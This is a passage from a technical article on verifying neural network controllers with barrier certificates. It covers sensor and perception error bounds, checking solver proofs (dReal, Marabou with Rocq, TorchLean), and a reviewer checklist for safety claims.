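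Sensor errors are harder to include because they enter through the network. An exact query needs an extra variable for each measurement, so the steering query would grow from two variables to four. The alternative is to multiply the sensor error by the network's greatest slope and treat the result as a command error. This needs no extra variables, but in the one-neuron example with c = 1 it reduces the proved tolerance from 0.45 to 0.26. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a similar allowance when a network replaces an optimisation-based controller, where a proved bound on the network's approximation error lets engineers design the original controller to tolerate that error.

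Some modelling errors are not small disturbances. For example, the steering car's model leaves out steering delay. Including the delay adds a state variable, and the enlarged system needs its own certificate.

The guarantee is usually weakest for perception. Tuncali and colleagues' controller receives the exact distance and angle errors, but a real car may have to estimate them from camera images. No short formula describes every image the camera could produce, so the error bound has to come from tests. The barrier proof remains valid, but the tests make the claim about the car statistical. If 3,000 independent trials contain no error above the bound, the tester can say with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about 0.1% of cases. At ten images per second, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one excessive error every 100 seconds on average.

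A monitor can check whether the observed motion stays within the model's error bounds, and switch to a backup controller if it doesn't. The backup needs its own safety argument because it may take over in a state outside the certified set.

### Checking the solver's answer

An "unsat" answer comes with no violating state to inspect, so a solver bug can easily go unnoticed. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014), by dReal's developers, describes an error in a standard C library that made sin(−2.437592) evaluate to more than 10⁵³ in one rounding mode. An interval solver that relied on this value could discard a box containing a real violation.

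dReal can record its search as a proof, which shows how the solver split the search region into boxes and why it discarded each one. A separate checker confirms that the boxes cover the region and checks the reasons with simple interval arithmetic. If the checker's bounds are too loose, it calls dReal to produce smaller boxes.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 916 inequalities from the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres. dReal returned "unsat" for 107 of them within five minutes each, and the checker validated 72 of those answers. The other 35 were too large or needed too many further splits to validate, but they may still be correct. dReal took 1.7 seconds to find one proof of more than two million lines, and checking it took 204 seconds.

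Such a proof shows only that the numerical constraints have no solution, not that the formula contains the right network or that the barrier conditions imply safety. The checker was a stand-alone program, and Gao and colleagues left implementing it in a proof assistant to future work, so Gao's description of the proofs as easy to check in a theorem prover was optimistic. The current dReal has no listed option for printing a proof.

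*Vancomycert* connects a network verifier to a proof assistant, which raises difficulties that would also affect a barrier proof. The Vehicle language translates a single description of the required network property into queries for the verifier Marabou and a statement for the proof assistant Rocq. A proof in Rocq then shows that any network with this property keeps the drug concentration within the safe limit, however many doses the network gives.

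Rocq receives Marabou's result as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. If Marabou or the translation contains a bug, Rocq can still accept the final theorem.

The translation also caused trouble with strict inequalities. To prove that a value is at most a limit, the verifier must search for a value strictly above it. Marabou can't express that search, so the translation also includes values equal to the limit. *Vancomycert* calls this change unsound, but it is safe when the search returns "unsat", because adding possible violations can't hide a real one. It can, however, cause a false alarm when a value exactly equals the limit.

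The proof avoids this by splitting the property. When the concentration is at most 99% of the safe limit, the network's dose must keep it strictly below the limit. In the last 1% below the limit, the dose must be smaller than a chosen ε, and the proof treats it as zero. The deployed system must therefore also round such doses down to zero.

The theorem also counts only the controller's doses toward the total concentration, not any drug already in the patient's blood. The proof could probably include that drug, since its level only declines once the body has absorbed it. A proof assistant can't detect this gap because it checks whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, so a person still has to check that the theorem describes the intended system.

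*TorchLean* (2026) reduces the need to trust the verifier. A program outside the Lean proof assistant computes bounds on a network, and a checker in Lean replays them, which took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per example in a test on a classifier. The same approach can check bounds for a neural controller and its Lyapunov function, and TorchLean can also represent single-precision arithmetic explicitly. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) similarly takes an invariant set from a reachability tool and proves in differential dynamic logic that the set guarantees safety for unlimited time.

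Without a proof checker, the user can repeat the query in a second solver that shares little code with the first. To find mistakes in the formula, the user can also reverse the sign of the controller's output, which should usually make the decrease query return a violation. Another test is to remove the Lie derivative from that query and search only for a state with B = 0. If this search returns "unsat", the formula describes an empty surface, and the decrease query would return "unsat" for any controller.

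### A checklist for reviewers

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the theorem describe the intended task? | The initial set, unsafe set and region of interest in physical units, and a proof that the surface B = 0 does not reach the region's edge |
| Is it the deployed network? | Matching checksums for the weights, and a comparison of the formula with the deployed code, including input scaling and output limits |
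| Do the queries test anything? | A violation when someone reverses the controller's sign, and a solution when the query asks only for B = 0 |
| How old can a command be? | The longest update period plus delay, a proof that covers both, and a response to missed deadlines |
| How large is the proved margin? | The decrease rate required in the query, since the smallest value found by sampling proves nothing |
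| Do all the errors fit within it together? | Bounds on rounding, quantization, sensor error, plant error and disturbances, in one combined condition |
| Which bounds are only statistical? | The test data, the operating conditions they cover, and the confidence level |
| Who checked the "unsat" answer? | The solver's version, settings and complete input, with a checked proof or a result from a second solver |
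| What does the proof assistant accept without proof? | A list of every axiom and the program that supplied it |
| What would make the proof out of date? | A rule to repeat the checks after retraining or after changes to the compiler, hardware, sensors or update period |
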